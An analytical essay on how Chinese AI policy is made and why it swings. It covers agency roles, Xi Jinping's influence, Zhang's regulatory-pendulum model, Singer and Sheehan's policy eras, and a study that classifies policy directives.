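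The generative AI rules were the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history and had the second-highest number of issuing agencies. This fits the pattern that documents with more issuers tend to change more, but the amount of change was unusual for a subject on which the CAC had obvious security concerns. Brussee suggests that companies could have presented slow AI development as a security risk, which would have let the CAC loosen the rules without abandoning its priorities.

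The CAC's rules on data exports show what can happen when it does not adjust in time. In 2022 it began requiring security assessments for data exports. These were so hard to carry out that they overwhelmed its local offices, which approved only a handful of exports in the first year or two. In 2024 it issued new rules that reversed many of the restrictions.

Brussee warns that 25 pairs are too few to establish what caused the changes, and that the possible causes are hard to separate. Ministries and companies may also keep negotiating in private during the comment period, so a change made after public consultation may not have resulted from it. His findings do not show how much private consultation matters, and it could matter more than public consultation. The scores also measure only how much text was rewritten, although a single added sentence exempting research can affect companies more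 than pages of new wording.

### Who does what in 2026

Since the Interim Measures, the leadership has divided AI policy among more agencies. The main source for this is a 2026 article by Sheehan, who cautions that outsiders' accounts of rivalry inside the bureaucracy are partly informed speculation.

The NDRC has gained the most. It coordinates policy, leads the AI+ plan and has considerable power over funding. It also has ties to several senior leaders, including Vice Premier He Lifeng, who used to run it. The NDRC oversees the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to make more economic use of data. This took some authority over data away from the CAC, which had concentrated on regulating data. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan suggests the appointment may have been a compromise.

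MOST has moved away from writing domestic rules. In the 2023 reorganisation it gave up peripheral work, such as agricultural science, to concentrate on long-term strategy, reform of the research system and technologies for which China depends on other countries. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry is meant to resemble the White House's science policy office. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of research in sensitive fields, including AI, but because of this change the MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

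The CAC remains the main regulator of AI models and has extended its work beyond political content. In 2025 its standards committee, TC260, and the national cybersecurity coordination body, CNCERT, published version 2.0 of an AI safety framework. It lists risks that include the loss of human control over AI, and it now guides new technical standards. Many of these standards come from WG9, a new TC260 working group on AI safety and security. Sheehan expects the group to become important in how China deals with the most advanced models. Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026.

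Agencies also competed over a Chinese counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. In 2024 the US government was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need one even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts concerned about safety pressed the government to create one. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris AI summit in 2025.

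CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan was told that it comes under the NDRC. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called CnAISDA's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. A year later Sheehan was unsure whether it had any power beyond that of its members, which include CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

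The Ministry of Commerce, which did not sign the Interim Measures, controls exports of AI technology. It proposed new export controls in October 2026. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

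## What Xi and the Party leadership decide, and why policy swings

The Party leadership sets the limits within which ministries bargain and decides which ministry does which job. Supporters of the top-down reading think these powers matter far more than who drafts the clauses.

### The case for control from the top

Xi sometimes settles particular questions himself. In late 2020 he decided to cancel the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government. He also gave ministries feedback on their plans for a crackdown on private tutoring. Sheehan cites both cases in his 2023 paper, although he does not think Xi managed the AI rules this way.

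Since 2025 Xi has taken a more visible part in AI policy. On 25 April that year the Politburo held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who helped set up China's first AI research institute in 1986, lectured and recommended policies. According to the official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi then said China should concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software, and let companies lead innovation. He told officials to support AI through tax policy, government procurement and intellectual property law. He also called for faster work on laws, standards and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

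Less than six weeks later, on 3 June, the leaders of the MIIT met to turn these instructions into a work programme. *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025) treats the meeting as the start of a national mobilisation. The minister, Li Lecheng, presented the meeting as a response to Xi's "important instructions". The ministry's priorities included more computing power, large models for manufacturing, technical standards and safeguards at every stage of development. Johnson argues that private companies must now serve the Party's goals to get state money, contracts and data. Under a 2025 plan, for example, firms that join major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools.

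In late January 2026, Xi told officials from across the country that AI was as transformative as the steam engine but must not "spiral out of control" (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026). On 17 July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for open-source development, permanent human control of AI, respect for different cultures and a major role for the United Nations (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). He also announced help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI (China Daily, *Xi calls for equitable AI governance*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took Xi's attendance as a sign that China was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

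Other leaders have taken on AI diplomacy. In October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang met foreign executives, including Tim Cook, and welcomed their support for a new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

Bartley argues that the leadership has weakened the independence of ministries and local governments by treating AI as a matter of national security. Under an older theory, "fragmented authoritarianism", these bodies have enough independence to pull policy in different directions. Local governments could lead the development of AI while China could still buy the foreign technology it needed. Once the United States restricted exports, Beijing took closer control of chips and computing power, because local subsidies had not produced enough of either. China had planned to make 70 percent of the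 semiconductors it used by 2025, but made an estimated 30 percent in 2024. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

This evidence strongly suggests that Xi and the leadership set the direction of AI policy. The MIIT meeting is especially useful because it connects a speech to a ministry's programme. But Xi's instructions were broad, and the ministry was already responsible for industrial AI and much of the work on standards, so it could easily have presented its own plans as his. Bartley's evidence is mostly about chips and local governments, so it does not settle who decides what a chatbot company must do.

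### Xi's influence on the text of the rules

In 2023, Sheehan gave two reasons to doubt that Xi had managed the early AI regulations. State media often describe Xi as directing a policy, but they had not done so for these rules. Sheehan also considers a hard line and a refusal to compromise on difficult trade-offs to be the usual signs of Xi's involvement, and the rules showed neither. China's "zero COVID" policy, which Xi tied to himself and which shut major cities for months, showed both.

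The argument about state media is reasonable but limited, since Xi could have intervened without publicity. The argument about compromise has a more serious weakness, because an observer who treats harshness as the sign of Xi's involvement will miss any time he told officials to be lenient. The 2023 decision to put AI development ahead of strict control might have been one such time. Sheehan's evidence therefore counts against Xi having dictated the early clauses, but it cannot rule out that he ordered officials to loosen them.

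Sheehan's first reason has not applied to the general direction of policy since 2025. The official news agency has credited Xi with a long list of instructions on AI, and a minister has publicly organised his work around them. In 2018 Xi asked only that AI be safe, reliable and controllable, but by 2025 he was naming the kinds of system officials should build to achieve this.

Xi's recorded instructions are much less specific than the text of a regulation. In December 2025 regulators published draft rules for companion chatbots, which many people use as friends or romantic partners. Under the draft, companies could not design products to replace social interaction, and they had to build emotional profiles of users so that they could step in if someone seemed likely to self-harm. The official report of Xi's speech to the Politburo in April mentioned none of this. His warning about AI spiralling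 out of control came a month after the draft, so it cannot have prompted the rules. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to a University of Cologne blog. Xi's general concern about risk may have encouraged the regulators, but there is no sign that he chose emotional dependence as the problem or decided how to address it.

Cai Qi now chairs the Party commission above the CAC, a post Xi previously held. This suggests that Xi has delegated some routine supervision of internet and AI policy. It does not show that he has lost interest or control, because Cai is his chief of staff and, in Sheehan's words, his "right-hand man".

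Xi also has a more indirect connection to AI policy through economic planning. Xi chairs the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office. He Lifeng used to head the NDRC, which coordinates AI policy, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie heads it now. These ties may give Xi as much access to AI policy as he once had through the CAC, though Sheehan cautions that outsiders cannot tell how much influence they bring in practice.

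### How Zhang explains the swings

Even if the leadership controls the direction of policy, somebody has to explain why the direction changes so abruptly. Zhang's dynamic pyramid places the top leaders above the regulators, with companies and the public below them. In the interview with Hendrix, Zhang describes what happens when those at the top depend on the people beneath them for information:

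1. The leaders support an industry, or their wishes are unclear, so regulators leave it alone.
2. Problems grow, but news of them reaches the top late or in a distorted form.
3. The leaders become alarmed and signal that they want tighter control.
4. Regulators compete to show their loyalty and go too far.
5. Investors and companies suffer, and news of this damage is also slow to reach the leaders.
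6. The leaders eventually reverse course, and regulators ease off.

Zhang calls the result a "regulatory pendulum swing". The main example is the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. For more than a decade, regulators had let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny. Many of these firms used a legal structure that let them raise money abroad despite Chinese limits on foreign investment. The structure's legality was unclear, and agencies such as the Ministry of Commerce avoided examining mergers that involved it, as Zhang explained in a Project Syndicate interview republished by The Strategist.

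Ant's share sale ended this tolerance. Ant presented itself as a technology company, which helped it avoid the requirements for financial firms and gave it a valuation of about $320 billion, more than JP Morgan's. Financial regulators feared that such a large and lightly regulated lender could endanger the financial system. When Ma attacked them in a speech, they reported the matter to the leadership, and the government stopped the sale two days before it was due.

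Other agencies then joined in. On 24 December 2020 the market regulator announced an investigation of Alibaba in one sentence on its website. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13 percent the next trading day, which wiped out over $100 billion in market value. Four months later the regulator fined the company $2.8 billion, and the shares rose 7 percent because investors had expected worse. Alibaba lost more than 75 percent of its market value during the crackdown. The government did not clearly signal that it would ease the crackdown until early 2022, by Zhang's reckoning about 18 months after it began.

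Sheehan uses the Ant case as an example of Xi deciding personally, but Zhang points out that the regulators already wanted to stop the sale and brought the problem to the top. Xi may therefore have made the final decision while relying on information from agencies with a strong interest in the outcome. Zhang thinks the regulators were genuinely concerned about financial risk, but that the later campaign against the whole industry was more political.

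### Lenient AI rules and a possible late correction

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that foreigners pay too much attention to the restrictions in China's AI rules. In Zhang's view, measures such as the 2023 generative AI rules give the public little protection and do more to help the industry. They help it through what lawyers call the expressive power of law, its ability to change behaviour by announcing what the government wants. When a rule promises support for AI, investors, companies and local officials take it as a sign that it is safe to commit money, even if the rule itself provides no funding. The government also invests in AI companies through public funds, so it has a direct stake in their growth.

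Zhang worries that if regulators hold back while the leadership promotes AI, they may not report or address harms until they become serious. University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* warns that by the time top policymakers understand the full effects, it may be too late to reverse them. Policymakers might then respond with another crackdown.

AI may not follow the same path as e-commerce and online finance, because regulators did not leave it alone for a decade. Since 2018, the CAC has required security assessments of online services that can influence public opinion, and Zhang accepts that it has consistently policed political content. The algorithm registry should also reveal problems sooner.

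The softening of the generative AI rules is another difficulty for Zhang's model. Companies and scholars objected to the April 2023 draft, and the CAC had issued a much looser version by July. Within weeks, people with the power to change the policy had learned of its drawbacks. The model may therefore work better for harms that regulators have little reason to look for than for censorship, which they watch closely, or obstacles to growth, which companies are eager to report. It also doesn't predict when the next swing will come, so the absence of an AI crackdown so far does not disprove it.

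### Technological confidence and the economy

Singer and Sheehan divide AI policy since 2017 into four eras and attribute the changes of direction to what the leaders believe about China's position. The leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong.

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese technology | Economy | Policy |
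|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but able to catch up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Penalties for technology companies; the first AI regulations |
| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; a larger role for economic planners |
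| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek | Weak growth; investors wary | A push to use AI, along with new controls |

The change between the second and third eras is the clearest. In 2021 Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought stricter rules would do little harm. ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind in a more important technology. At about the same time, the United States restricted chip exports, the property market slumped and people protested against COVID lockdowns. The leadership had accepted large losses to discipline the technology companies, but now it needed them to grow.

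DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025 made China's technology look strong again, but venture capital investment in the country's AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that the two causes of policy swings, technological confidence and the economy, had moved in opposite directions. They did not predict which would have more influence on policy.

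Their own figures suggest that the two causes were never so closely linked. Growth was healthy during the Go-Go Era, yet regulation stayed light. The crackdown began in 2020, when the pandemic had cut growth to 2.3 percent. The leaders' view of China's technology fits both periods better than the state of the economy does, but this view is hard to measure separately from the policy it is supposed to explain. Even after DeepSeek's success, Xi told the Politburo that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and key technologies.

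Singer and Sheehan also offer another reason for the looser approach to chatbots. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer, while a social media post can reach millions, so the Party may consider a forbidden statement about Taiwan less dangerous when it comes from a chatbot. Regulators could then relax somewhat even if the leaders felt confident about technology.

Singer and Sheehan's theory is compatible with Zhang's. They mainly explain why leaders decide to tighten or loosen control, while Zhang explains why the agencies carry the decision too far.

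### Growth and control since DeepSeek

Officials have tightened some controls since early 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. After a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode crashed in March 2025, killing three students inside, regulators slowed approvals of self-driving systems. When the AI developer Zhipu prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of complying with at least six AI regulations, The Star reports. The rules on companion chatbots followed in April 2026.

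The leadership kept promoting AI during the same period. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI+ and new forms of "intelligent economy", according to Jiemian News. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chen still described the aim as healthy and orderly development.

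Over these two years the leaders have pressed for growth and control together, rather than swinging between them like a pendulum. They have added restrictions against particular dangers they see, such as emotional dependence, road deaths or the loss of valuable expertise, but none of these measures resembles the general campaign of 2020. This mixture may reflect the leaders' confidence about the technology and anxiety about the economy. It could also be an early stage of a tighter period. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* sees signs that the leadership is considering a looser approach, but warns that the Party's instinct to overregulate could frustrate Xi's ambitions.

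### Counting changes in AI directives

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, looked for such shifts in a very large collection of Chinese policy documents. They compared pairs of directives (paragraphs that each contain a distinct instruction) to see whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier policy, or concerned something else. They trained a language model on 1,000 expert-labelled pairs covering all kinds of policy, then used it to classify pairs of AI directives from 1980 to 2024.

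The model classified the great majority of the 65,311 pairs from the Xi era as unrelated. It found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals in that era, compared with 36 expansions and 10 restrictions under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao.

These figures show whether policies expanded or narrowed. An expansion is any increase in a policy's coverage, resources, obligations or strictness. A larger subsidy counts, and so does a directive that extends a labelling requirement from AI-generated video to text. A restriction is any narrowing, which includes relaxing a company's duties. A crackdown could therefore produce many expansions, so the figures do not show that the government almost always encourages AI.

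Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not tightened steadily, contrary to what Western media often suggest. Their totals cannot show this, because they count new controls and new support together. The totals also cannot show whether policy swings like a pendulum, as Zhang argues, because they combine the Go-Go and Crackdown years with most of the Catch-Up years and leave out changes in enforcement, such as the sudden investigation of Alibaba. The data also end before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the controls that followed it.

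The labels are uncertain too. In 20 cases, two experts both judged that a later directive had continued, expanded or restricted an earlier one, but they agreed on which of the three in only 7. The trained model's labels match the experts' about as well as the experts' labels match each other, so it has probably misclassified many individual pairs of directives.

The study gives clearer evidence that national and ministry documents change policy more often than provincial ones. The model identified an expansion, restriction or reversal in 9.7 percent of pairs in which the later document was national, 7.6 percent in which it came from a ministry and 1.6 percent in which it was provincial. Provinces mostly continued existing policy, but their rates of change ranged from 0.5 percent in Jilin to 15.5 percent in Anhui. Provincial documents still account for roughly three-quarters of the expansions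 under Xi because the collection contains so many of them.

The higher rate at the centre supports the view that Beijing makes most new decisions and the provinces carry them out. It is weaker evidence that Xi himself is in control, because ministries issued the later document in more than four-fifths of the central pairs.
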